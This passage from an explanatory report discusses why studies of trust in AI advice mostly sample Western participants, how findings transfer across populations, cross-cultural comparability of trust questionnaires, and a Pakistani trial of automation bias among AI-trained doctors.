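The simplest reason that samples are mostly Western is that researchers study people near them, and most of the researchers work in Western countries. Septiandri and colleagues reanalysed the CHI data and found that papers with authors in several countries were less likely to have exclusively Western participants, but only 23% of the papers had such authors.

Language requirements further limit who can take part. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), which tested the tone of an AI's explanations, accepted MTurk workers from only six countries because the experiment was in English. This restriction is sensible because a participant who misreads the advice might seem to distrust it, but if every team did the same, people who don't speak English would never be studied.

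Researchers can also recruit from panels in other languages. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from several AI systems on 348 people, entirely in Japanese, through the crowdsourcing platform Lancers. A team that doesn't speak Japanese could do the same, but it would need someone to translate the questions, check that the advice sounded equally confident in Japanese, and read any written answers.

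Translation and recruitment may be greater obstacles than paying participants. The 398 people in *Who Thinks First?* received $30 each, nearly $12,000 in total, and including Indians cost no more per person than including Americans. An equally large sample of Hindi speakers would cost another $12,000, plus the cost of translation and perhaps of a new way to find participants. A researcher with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer to run a second experiment in English.

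Sometimes the right participants are hard to recruit, whatever the pay. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested ways to reduce inappropriate reliance, recruited English speakers in Britain and the United States. One task required doctors, and Prolific had so few that the researchers used 20 per group instead of the 30 they used elsewhere. They also excluded anyone whose unaided answers were close to guesswork, in case they had lied about being a doctor. Finding enough doctors in Pakistan through a panel would probably be even harder.

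Countries can also be left out of a study because the AI model it uses is unavailable there. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) covered 1,100 people across five continents, in countries chosen partly for their cultural distance from one another. The researchers had planned to include China, but the model they were using was inaccessible there.

Researchers who overcome all this may still have trouble publishing the results. In *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction*, Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 16 researchers who study the Global South, roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Participants described reviewers who asked why a study in Kenya or Nigeria was interesting, which the participants thought nobody would ask about a study in the United States. One reviewer had asked why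 small businesses in Africa would want generative AI, although many were already using it.

Several participants had faced demands to prove that their findings applied elsewhere, even when they had presented the work as a case study. They also felt pressure to name the country in the title. A researcher working on Kazakhstan described a vicious circle in which reviewers wanted citations to earlier research on a place that hardly anyone had studied. If reviewers do treat non-Western work this way, its authors have good reason to limit their claims. That would fit the explainable-AI audit, in which a smaller share of the non-WEIRD papers drew unrestricted conclusions, but nine papers are too few to test the idea.

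The focus groups are better evidence that biased reviews of research on the Global South happen than of how common they are. Nigatu and colleagues sought out people with experience of this research or of biased reviews, and 13 of the 16 worked at North American institutions. Ten reported such reviews. The study did not compare acceptance rates, and researchers who study Western populations also face questions about novelty and generalizability. Some participants blamed overworked reviewers more than prejudice, and those who had helped run conferences said that dismissive reviews sometimes came from the Global South as well. Even occasional demands to justify studying Kenya give a doctoral student who needs a publication a reason to run the experiment on Americans instead.

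## What it takes for a finding to hold in another population

People who say that a finding generalizes can mean several different things. Suppose an experiment on Americans finds that a warning about AI errors lowers over-reliance by 10 percentage points, mostly among people who use AI often. The claim that this finding holds in Kenya could mean any of the following:

- The effect exists there, so the warning changes how often Kenyans follow wrong advice.
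- The effect has the same direction, so the warning lowers over-reliance instead of raising it.
- The effect has the same size, about 10 points.
- The effect depends on the same moderators, so the warning works best on frequent AI users in Kenya too. A moderator is a characteristic, such as experience with AI, on which the size or direction of an effect depends.

Each of the first three claims is stricter than the one before. The claim about moderators is separate and can be true even when the claim about size is false. For example, if the warning works mainly on frequent users in both countries, and Kenya has fewer of them, the average effect in Kenya will be smaller.

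How much of a finding has to hold in another population depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to show the warning to Kenyan users mostly needs to know whether it helps or harms. A hospital that wants to know how many misdiagnoses the warning would prevent needs the size of the effect. Someone predicting the effect in a country where nobody has run the experiment needs to know the moderators, the factors that make the effect larger or smaller.

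### Average trust and the effect of a warning

None of these claims is about how much people trust AI to begin with. Here are imaginary results from three countries where researchers tested the same warning and measured trust on a seven-point scale:

| | Trust without the warning | Trust with the warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Country B | 4.1 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
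| Country C | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

People in country A trust AI far more than people in country B, but the warning has the same effect in both. The warning doesn't work in country C, even though people there start out trusting AI as much as people in A. An international survey could therefore rank the three countries by trust without showing where the warning would work.

Starting levels matter near the ends of a scale. A warning can't lower over-reliance by 10 percentage points where people follow only 5% of wrong advice. The choice of units matters too. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 20% to 10% are equal in percentage points, but the first removes a sixth of the errors and the second removes half. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether those effects are the same size.

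### Adjusting for a different mix of people

When an effect differs between groups, its average depends on how many people belong to each group. If the effect within each group is the same in both places, a researcher can calculate the average for a target population, meaning the people to whom she wants to apply the finding:

effect in the target population = sum, over all groups, of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

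Suppose the warning cuts over-reliance by 12 points among frequent AI users and by 4 points among novices. Frequent users make up 75% of an online panel but only 25% of the target population.

| | Frequent users | Novices | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 75% × 12 = 9 | 25% × 4 = 1 | 10 points |
| Target population | 25% × 12 = 3 | 75% × 4 = 3 | 6 points |

The panel study correctly measured the effect on its own participants, but anyone who expected the same 10-point effect in the target population would overestimate it by two-thirds.

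The target population could be in another country, or it could be the general public in the panel's own country. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) covers methods for both cases. Statisticians usually speak of generalizability when the participants come from the target population, as when a researcher applies results from an American panel to all American adults. They speak of transportability when the target population lies at least partly outside the population sampled, as when she applies those results to Kenyans. The calculations are the same, but applying the results to Kenyans requires stronger assumptions because no Kenyans took part.

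The adjustment also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the panel study had 300 frequent users and 100 novices, half of each group saw the warning, and people's over-reliance rates had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 30 points. With 95% margins of error, the estimated effect is then 10 ± 6 points for the panel and 6 ± 9 points for the target population. The second margin is wider because half of the estimated effect and most of the uncertainty now come from the 100 novices. The researcher could be confident that the warning worked on the panel, but not that it would work at all in the target population.

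The formula cannot give a single answer when the panel lacks a group found in the target population. Suppose 25% of the target population are frequent users, 45% are novices and 30% have never used AI, but the panel includes only the first two groups. Those groups contribute 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 points to the average reduction in over-reliance. Without data on people who have never used AI, the average could be 4.8 points if the warning has no effect on them, or 8.4 points if it cuts their over-reliance by 12 points.

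*Generalizability is not optional* uses an effect unrelated to AI to show that even a well-replicated finding may not hold in another population. Researchers in different countries and laboratories had repeatedly found that people tend to sacrifice more for those who are socially close to them. The paper's team adapted the usual experiment for places in Bangladesh and Indonesia where literacy was low and resources were scarce. Closeness had no independent effect on generosity there, but it did among American participants. The team's checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully explain the result.

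An unmeasured moderator can also make the answer wrong. Suppose the 4-point effect among novices is an average of 8 points for those who read English easily and zero for those who don't, with half of the panel's novices in each group. If only one in ten novices in the target population reads English easily, the effect on novices there is 0.8 points and the overall average is 3.6, not 6. A researcher who never asked about English couldn't detect the error. Many studies don't report how much participants knew about AI, so nobody can adjust their published results for it.

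Finally, people in the same group may respond differently in different places. "Frequent user" could describe both a programmer in Lagos who sees the AI's code fail every day and a student in Toronto who asks it for essay ideas and seldom learns that it was wrong. Here too, the difference may come from an unmeasured moderator, such as how often people see the AI fail. The treatment itself can also change. For example, a warning written in English may sound less urgent in translation.

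### Deciding what to adjust for

Researchers therefore need a way to choose which characteristics to measure. Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, recommend drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marking where the two populations differ. Researchers can then use simple rules to work out which comparisons and projections their data can support.

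In one diagram for the warning, a person's country affects how much experience he has with AI, and his experience affects how he responds. If country has no other effect, the researcher can measure experience and use the formula. In a second diagram, country also affects how well the AI writes in his language, and so how easily he spots its errors. The researcher then has to measure that as well, or run the experiment in the second country.

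We cannot tell from the panel data alone which diagram is right. But drawing one lets a critic dispute a particular arrow, which is more useful than a general complaint that the sample was WEIRD.

*Methods in causal inference part 3* gives the acronym WEIRD a new meaning, "wrongly estimated inferences due to inappropriate restriction and distortion". A study in any country is weird in this sense if its conclusions suffer from certain biases, including bias from who took part. For example, a study of Nigerian graduates could be weird if it draws conclusions about all Nigerians.

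### Significant in one country but not in another

Researchers who find a statistically significant effect in one country but not in another may conclude that the countries differ. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, explain why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose a warning is estimated to lower over-reliance by 25 points in Germany and by 10 points in Brazil. Each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the true value. The German effect is statistically significant because it is 2.5 standard errors from zero, while the Brazilian effect is one standard error from zero and is not significant. But the difference between the countries is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily produce it.

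Results that look far apart can be compatible. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Most researchers would dismiss a result with p = 0.2 and call one with p = 0.005 strong evidence, but *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that the two are only 1.53 standard errors apart. The difference between two equally precise estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either one, so the gap is 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

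Mixed results are common even when the true effect is identical everywhere. An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. If researchers run such an experiment in two countries where the true effect is that size, exactly one result will be significant 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With ten such countries, all ten results will be significant only 11% of the time.

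The solution is to test the difference between the countries directly, but this takes many more people. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare experiments that use different scales. For 80% power at the usual threshold for significance, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With *n* people in each arm (each version of the experiment), this gives:

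- smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect in one country ≈ 2.8 × √(2/*n*)
- smallest difference it can reliably detect between two countries ≈ 2.8 × √(4/*n*)

| People per arm in each country | Effect in one country | Difference between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 784 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The first row roughly matches the group sizes in the writing experiment with American and Indian participants, and the second is close to the scale of a set of chatbot experiments in ten countries.

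If over-reliance rates again have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with 100 people per arm in each country has an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect in one country. It has the same chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if their effects differ by about 17 points. If the warning cut over-reliance by 12 points in the first country, it would have to raise it by about 5 points in the second to reach that difference. If the warning had no effect in the second country, the experiment would detect the difference only about half the time.

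A difference of 0.20, or 6 points, would mean that the warning was half as effective in the second country. That could easily matter to someone deciding whether to use the warning, but an experiment with 100 people per arm in each country would have only a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Raising the chance to 80% would take 784 people per arm, or 3,136 in all.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two countries are alike. With 100 people per arm in each country, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is about 0.39 standard deviations, or nearly 12 points. The true effects could differ by that much in either direction even if both countries produced the same estimate.

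### The case for worrying less

The best reason to worry less about WEIRD samples comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a test of whether psychological effects vary from place to place. The project repeated 28 published studies with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories.

The researchers divided the studies into two sets, each taking about half an hour, and gave each sample one set. Participants did nearly identical tasks everywhere, in person for 79 samples and entirely online for 46. Teams working in other languages translated the materials, then translated them back to check the meaning. The researchers registered their procedures and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most interesting result.

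Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated in the expected direction, though they were usually weaker than before. Among the 26 effects expressed in standard deviations, the median fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. But location explained few of the failures. When an effect was absent overall, it was typically absent from more than 90% of the individual samples. Eight of the effects that replicated were significant in at least 89% of samples.

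Klein and colleagues also estimated how much each effect varied between samples beyond what chance would produce. The standard deviation of the true effects was near zero for 19 of the 28, about 0.10 for eight, and 0.24 for one. If a warning had an average effect of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, its effect would be between about 0.20 and 0.60 in most places. It would help nearly everywhere, but three times as much in some places as in others.

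They also found that results for the same effect in different samples were strongly correlated (0.782), while results for different effects in the same sample were almost uncorrelated (0.004). Knowing the effect was therefore much more useful for predicting a result than knowing the sample. The second figure mainly shows that no sample had generally larger effects than the others. Countries could still differ in how they respond to particular treatments, because a stronger than average response to one treatment and a weaker response to another would cancel out.

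In an exploratory analysis, the researchers scored each country on the WEIRD traits and divided the samples at the average score. Only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between the WEIRD and less WEIRD groups. These examples show how differently the comparison could turn out:

| Finding | Effect in WEIRD samples | Effect in less WEIRD samples |
|---|---|---|
| People think a writer believes an essay's argument even if someone else chose the position | 1.81 | 1.84 |
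| The wording of a question changes whether people sort objects by a rule or by resemblance | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| People associate the north of a city with wealth | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The effect in the first row was the same size in WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, even though the original study found it much stronger among Americans (2.47) than among Japanese participants (0.74). However, Many Labs 2 included only one sample from Japan. In the less WEIRD samples, the second effect had the same direction but was about 40% smaller, and the third was close to zero.

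The third result may have more to do with geography than psychology. In the original study, Americans associated wealth with the north and participants in Hong Kong associated it with the south, presumably because of where rich people lived locally. People everywhere may assume that an unfamiliar city is laid out like their own. The effect would then depend on the same moderator in every country, even though its size and direction could differ.

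Many Labs 2 is good evidence against assuming that every Western finding will change in another country. If an effect appears in Ohio but not in Warsaw, chance or a weak original study is often a more likely explanation than culture.

### Which people and which effects

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reply that the project could not have found much cultural variation because its samples contained so little. The three researchers who wrote the original WEIRD paper are among these critics, so they have a stake, but the composition of the samples supports them. About 39% of participants were in the United States. The project recruited through universities and MTurk, and the average age was about 22 in one set of studies and 23 in the other. On the survey-based measure of cultural distance,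 the average sample was 0.055 from the United States, closer than Germany (0.069 in the data the critics used). Some countries are about 0.3 away, but 91% of the samples were within 0.15.

The division into two groups also combined some dissimilar places and separated some similar ones. Chile counted as WEIRD, along with Germany and Sweden, but Uruguay and Costa Rica did not. The researchers assigned culture by the sample's location, although 61% of participants in the United Arab Emirates and 45% in Canada were born elsewhere.

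Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated a project with the same mix of countries, in which they could set the influence of culture themselves:

effect in a country = American effect × (1 − influence × the country's distance from the United States ÷ the largest distance)

An effect disappears in the most distant countries when influence is set to 1 and halves there when influence is set to 0.5. For a typical American effect of 0.35, comparing WEIRD and less WEIRD samples detected the variation 28% of the time when the effect disappeared and 4% when it halved. A project like this could therefore miss large cultural differences in most of the effects it tested.

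The simulation does not show that Many Labs 2 actually missed differences between populations. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the real data using cultural distance instead of the two groups, the conclusions hardly changed. Several of the real effects were also three to five times as large as the simulated one, so variation in them would have been easier to detect. But counting differences in three of 28 effects understates how common variation was, because about half of the effects did not replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist can vary little. All three differences were among the 14 effects that clearly replicated, so 21% of those effects varied.

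Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), who also found little variation between populations, acknowledge in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* that the multi-laboratory projects behind the estimates in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* typically sampled people in WEIRD countries, and that effects may vary more elsewhere. *Under my umbrella* adds that projects like Many Labs 2 probably underestimate variation because every site repeats the same procedure. Companies that sell AI systems, by contrast, change the wording, the language and often the model from one market to another.

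The choice of effects also limits the conclusions. Researchers nominated more than 100, and the organizers favoured those that were short, often cited and easy to test in a web browser. They also deliberately included some they expected to vary. Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, calls the result an "idiosyncratically selected subset of effects", and Klein and colleagues agree that it was not representative. The 28 studies covered subjects such as moral dilemmas, attitudes to risk and the framing of choices, but none tested how people respond to advice from a machine.

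Responses to AI advice may vary more than these effects because they depend on people's experience with a product, while judging a moral dilemma requires no such experience. If people learn how far to trust an AI from how well it performs in their own language, they could rely on it heavily in English but only lightly in Yoruba. People also have different alternatives to AI. A patient who can phone a doctor risks less by rejecting a chatbot's advice than one who lives a day's journey from a clinic.

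Other parts of the response may be much the same everywhere. A fluent, confident answer could be persuasive in any country, and most people may become more careful after seeing an AI fail. Many Labs 2 makes it reasonable to guess that a warning that works on students in Boston will also work, at least partly, on students in Santiago. The project is a much poorer guide to how a farmer in rural Bangladesh would respond the first time he used a chatbot, because it recruited few people like him, if any.

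## Whether trust questionnaires mean the same thing across languages and countries

To compare trust in AI between people in Boston and rural Bangladesh, researchers need a measure that works the same way in both places. In a typical questionnaire, people rate statements such as "the AI is reliable" on a scale such as 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. If the average is 5.0 in one country and 4.5 in another, people in the first may trust AI more, but the same gap could appear even if both groups trust it equally.

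### How scores can differ when trust does not

Even a reasonable translation can slightly change what a statement means. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, gave students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey a questionnaire in their own languages. Half of its 18 statements are about smartphones in English and Chinese, but about mobile phones in general (*cep telefonu*) in Turkish. The English version also has separate statements about being confident in a navigation system, depending on it and relying on it. The Turkish version uses *güvenmek*, to trust, for all three.

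The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the new version back into the original language. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used several translators and four AI systems to translate ten short statements into Chinese. They still needed a second panel of bilingual experts because the first had struggled with "emotionally intelligent". They cite a review of more than 300 studies in which few teams reported systematically trying out their translation, and even fewer gave statistical evidence that the versions were equivalent.

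People also use rating scales differently. Some agree with most statements, and others stay near the midpoint. All of Chien's statements favour the technology, so a student who agreed with everything would get a high trust score. Researchers can check for this by adding statements that a trusting person should reject. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a national survey in China, answers to a positive statement about the competence of automated technology and a statement about being wary of it were barely related. A habit of agreeing could explain that, but a person can also think a system is capable and still be wary of it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) found that an established questionnaire measured trust and distrust as separate things, which supports the second explanation.

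Schmidmaier and colleagues found that Chinese and English-language participants gave similar ratings to a system that behaved empathetically, but the Chinese participants gave much higher ratings to one that did not. Neither a habit of agreeing nor a preference for the midpoint explains this alone, because the first would raise both ratings and the second would bring them closer together. Combined, the two habits could cancel out for the empathetic system and add up for the other. Alternatively, the Chinese participants may really have seen more empathy in the second system.

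Ratings also depend on what people have in mind. When asked about "generative AI", people in China might think of DeepSeek and people in the United States might think of ChatGPT. They might also compare it with a good local doctor or with having no doctor at all. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) partly addressed this by asking people in five countries about the same technology, facial recognition, after a two-minute video about its use in China and London. But participants had to imagine the technology being used in their own country, so their answers may partly reflect how much they trust their own police.

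Finally, people may have different ideas of what trust is. A common theory divides it into beliefs about competence, benevolence (whether the other party cares about one's interests) and integrity (whether it is truthful). In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people using statements about these beliefs and two other topics. The answers fell into three groups, which concerned what AI can do, whether it seems caring, and whether explanations and sources would increase trust. The integrity statements did not form a separate group, and most were grouped with competence. Chinese users may not separate an AI's honesty from its ability, but the survey had only two integrity statements, and Americans might have answered the same way.

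The third group of statements creates another difficulty. Someone who would trust AI more if it gave its sources may not trust it much now, but agreeing with that statement still raises her total score. Among people with similar scores on the other two groups of statements, those who scored higher on the third used AI less often.

### Three levels of comparability

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in each group compared. Researchers usually test for this with a simple model of how a person answers each statement:

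answer = intercept + (loading × trust) + chance

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the starting point, so two people with the same trust will tend to give different answers if their intercepts differ. Researchers check for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
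|---|---|---|
| Structure (configural) | Which statements belong together | Whether trust has the same parts |
| Loadings (metric) | Also, how much each answer rises with trust | How trust relates to other things, and how much a warning changes it |
| Intercepts (scalar) | Also, the starting point for each answer | Average trust |

Researchers first fit the model to both countries, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check whether each constraint makes the model fit the answers much worse. For example, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, accept a constraint if two measures of fit worsen by no more than small, fixed amounts.

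Suppose two groups trust an AI assistant equally, but a translator has turned "I can rely on it" into something closer to "I am dependent on it":

| Statement | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | 5 | 5 |
| It is good at its job | 5 | 5 |
| I trust its answers | 5 | 5 |
| I can rely on it | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The second group appears to trust the assistant half a point less only because one statement has a different intercept. If a warning about errors lowers every answer by one point, the averages fall to 4.0 and 3.5, and the measured effect is correctly one point in both groups. A questionnaire with unequal intercepts can therefore produce the wrong ranking of countries by trust in AI and still accurately measure the effect of a warning.

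Unequal loadings are more damaging. If the answer to the mistranslated statement fell by only half a point, the second group's average would drop by 0.875 points, to 3.625. The warning would then seem to have less effect in that group, even though it had changed trust equally in both.

These tests find statements that behave differently from the rest. If people in one country rate every statement half a point higher out of habit, no statement stands out, and the gap appears in the model as a real difference in trust. So a questionnaire can pass at all three levels and still rank countries wrongly.

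### Trust scales tested across countries

| Study | Countries or samples | Languages | People | Structure | Loadings | Intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chien | United States, Taiwan, Turkey | English, Chinese, Turkish | 360 | Same | Same, except for one statement in each half | No test reported |
| *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* | Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia, Mongolia | English and six local languages | 586 | Same, after dropping two statements | Passed a related test in 3 of 10 pairs of countries | No test reported |
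| Sun and colleagues | China, United States | Chinese, English | 1,426 | Same | Same | Partly the same |
| Schmidmaier and colleagues | A Chinese and an English sample | Chinese, English | 400 | Same | Same | Same |

Without a test of intercepts, Chien's averages are hard to interpret. On statements about the information a phone provides, American students averaged 4.02 out of 5 and Turkish students 3.07. The Turkish wording may have contributed to this gap, since an ordinary mobile phone provides less information than a smartphone. It probably does not explain the whole gap, because Turkish students also gave lower ratings than American students (3.51 against 4.02) on similar statements about the automated aids used in the experiment.

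The students also came from different kinds of departments. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2017), who published the data under the same title, list an information science school in Pittsburgh, a computer science department in Taipei and a psychology department in Istanbul. They call the questionnaire "robust across national cultures", which fairly describes its structure and most of its loadings, but not its averages.

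The five-country study tested whether the statements combined into scores in the same way in each pair of countries. Three of the ten pairs passed: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. Seven failed, though about two would be expected to fail by chance even if the scale worked identically everywhere, because each pair had to pass five tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The three passes are also uncertain, because samples of 107 to 133 people per country may be too small to detect real differences. People in Singapore could answer in English, Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so some of the failures may reflect differences between languages within Singapore.

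*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), which used the same scale in several regions, cites earlier evidence of partial invariance to support studying how trust relates to other variables. This is more cautious than ranking regions by trust, but the seven failures are a reason to doubt those relationships too.

Sun and colleagues found equal loadings in China and the United States, but had to let the intercepts of some statements differ. In their conclusion, they omit this qualification and say that the scale showed invariance across cultures. They also report that Americans were less likely than Chinese participants to belong to the group with the most trust and little sense of risk. This comparison of levels is sound only if it allows for the statements whose intercepts differed. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to Americans' greater discomfort with uncertainty, but they did not measure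 that discomfort. The Americans were also ten years older on average (42 against 32) and came from a different online panel.

The scale that passed at every level measures perceived empathy, and only one of its ten statements, "I trusted the system", mentions trust. Compared with the English version, that statement was less closely related to the others in an earlier German version and more closely related in Chinese. A single question of this kind may therefore measure something slightly different in each language. None of the four studies included a country in Africa or South Asia, so they provide little evidence on whether trust scores from Nigeria or India are comparable with American ones.

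### A Western idea of trust

In *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, Lin and Gelfand argue that the problem begins before anyone writes a questionnaire. Most international research on trust between people measures generalized trust, a default belief that strangers mean well. The standard question, which dates from Germany in 1948, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. Someone who trusts her relatives, neighbours and anyone they vouch for, but not strangers, would seem to have little trust by this measure.

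If the measures favour Western societies, countries that resemble those societies should score higher. Lin and Gelfand tested this with five datasets, three from surveys and two from economic games, each covering 35 to 100 countries.

| Characteristic of the country | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Cultural similarity to the United States | 0.16 |
| Quality of institutions, such as courts and government | 0.37 |
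| Individualism, judged from facts such as family size and divorce rates | 0.37 |
| Share of people with some college education | 0.11 (not statistically significant) |

The first correlation is weak, and similarity to the United States accounts for only about 3% of the variation in trust. The other two significant results are stronger, but bias is not the only explanation. People may actually trust strangers more where courts are honest, because doing so is safer. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which people trusted strangers more after experiencing simulated institutions that deterred corruption.

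Lin and Gelfand measured only trust in strangers or in people generally, so their results can't show whether low-scoring societies have as much trust in another form. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a low score means little trust in strangers and may not indicate how much people trust those they know.

The data do not cover AI, but questionnaires about AI can be similarly narrow if they have people judge a system in isolation. Lai and colleagues interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school, and many tied their trust to something outside the system, such as sources they could check or a human reviewer. One distrusted AI because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. Lai and colleagues treated privacy and accountability as context for trust and left them out of the final questionnaire. People might rank differently on a scale that included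 them, in China or elsewhere.

### Measuring what people do

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) divides measures into what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. Measures of behaviour avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because researchers don't have to translate phrases like "rely on" and participants don't have to decide whether to rate a feeling as a 5 or a 6.

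One such measure is the trust game, which researchers have also adapted for chatbots. The first player receives some money and decides how much to send to the second. The researchers multiply that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Suppose the first player has $10 and sends $6, which the researchers triple to $18. If the second player returns $9, the first ends up with $13, but if the second keeps everything, the first has only $4. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

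The trust game also has problems when researchers compare countries. Ten dollars might be half an hour's pay for one player and two days' pay for another, who may send less because she cannot afford to lose it. Researchers can adjust the sum to local wages, but a student and a farmer in the same country may still have very different incomes. An experienced panel worker may recognize the game, while a newcomer may think it is a test of generosity. Lin and Gelfand's criticism also applies to the game, since the second player is usually an anonymous stranger. The choice of measure also affects how countries compare. Institutional quality correlated at 0.70 with answers to the "most people" question, but only at 0.29 with the amount sent in the game.

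Following advice is closer to what people do with AI than answering a questionnaire is, but it depends on how much they already know. Suppose people in two countries trust an AI equally and follow it whenever they are unsure. If the questions leave people unsure 60% of the time in one country and 30% in the other, the first group will appear to rely on AI twice as much. Researchers can spot this more easily if they ask for an answer before showing the advice. Practice with the task can also change how much people rely on AI, even when their trust is the same. In Chien's study, students directed five simulated drones with help from an automated target finder, and those who played a lot of video games may have needed less of that help.

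Trust ratings were only weakly related to how often these students followed the target finder (r = 0.138), accounting for about 2% of the variation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a stronger but still moderate link. A country could therefore rank high on a trust questionnaire and low on following advice without either measurement being wrong.

Differences in stakes and familiarity matter less when researchers compare the effect of a warning across countries, because people with and without the warning in the same country face the same conditions. These differences can still change the size of the effect. If the bonus for a right answer is worth a day's pay, people may check the AI carefully even without a warning, so adding one would improve their checking less.

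## Automation bias and algorithm aversion outside Western samples

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether wrong advice from ChatGPT would mislead doctors who had taken a course on ChatGPT's weaknesses. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured what the doctors did with the advice instead of asking how much they trusted it.

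### Doctors in Pakistan

The 44 participants had medical degrees and were registered with Pakistan's medical council. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output.

Each doctor had 75 minutes, in person or by video, to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The researchers offered everyone recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, they had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Using the AI was optional, and doctors could also consult conventional medical resources. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

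Akhtar and colleagues (2025) set out the scoring in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's advance registration. For each patient, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
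|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Choice of likeliest diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are slightly larger than the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 22 doctors. Each group diagnosed 132 cases in total. If those results were all independent, the margin of error on the difference in reasoning scores would be about 6 points. But a doctor who does well on one case tends to do well on others, and a correlation of only 0.2 between one doctor's results would widen the margin to nearly 9 points, which would still leave the effect clearly above zero.

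The 14 points are an average over all six cases, including three where both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. That estimate may be slightly off, because a doctor who caught one error might have started to doubt the good advice too.

A more serious problem is that no group worked without AI. On the three altered cases, the trial compares doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who received right advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. If doctors would score 65% on such cases without AI and 85% with good advice, a group that ignored every wrong recommendation would score 65% on three cases and 85% on the other three, or 75% overall. It would score 10 points lower than the other group even though the errors had misled nobody.

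The researchers attribute the decline to automation bias, which probably explains some of it, since a doctor who reads a fluent argument for the wrong disease has to find a reason to reject it. They could learn how much by counting the final diagnoses that repeated the planted errors, or by adding a group without AI.

The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped. Two related Pakistani trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also tested doctors who had received AI training.

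### Is the bias stronger in Pakistan?

A trial in one country can show that an effect exists there, but not whether it is stronger or weaker than elsewhere. Comparing its result with one from another study rarely helps.

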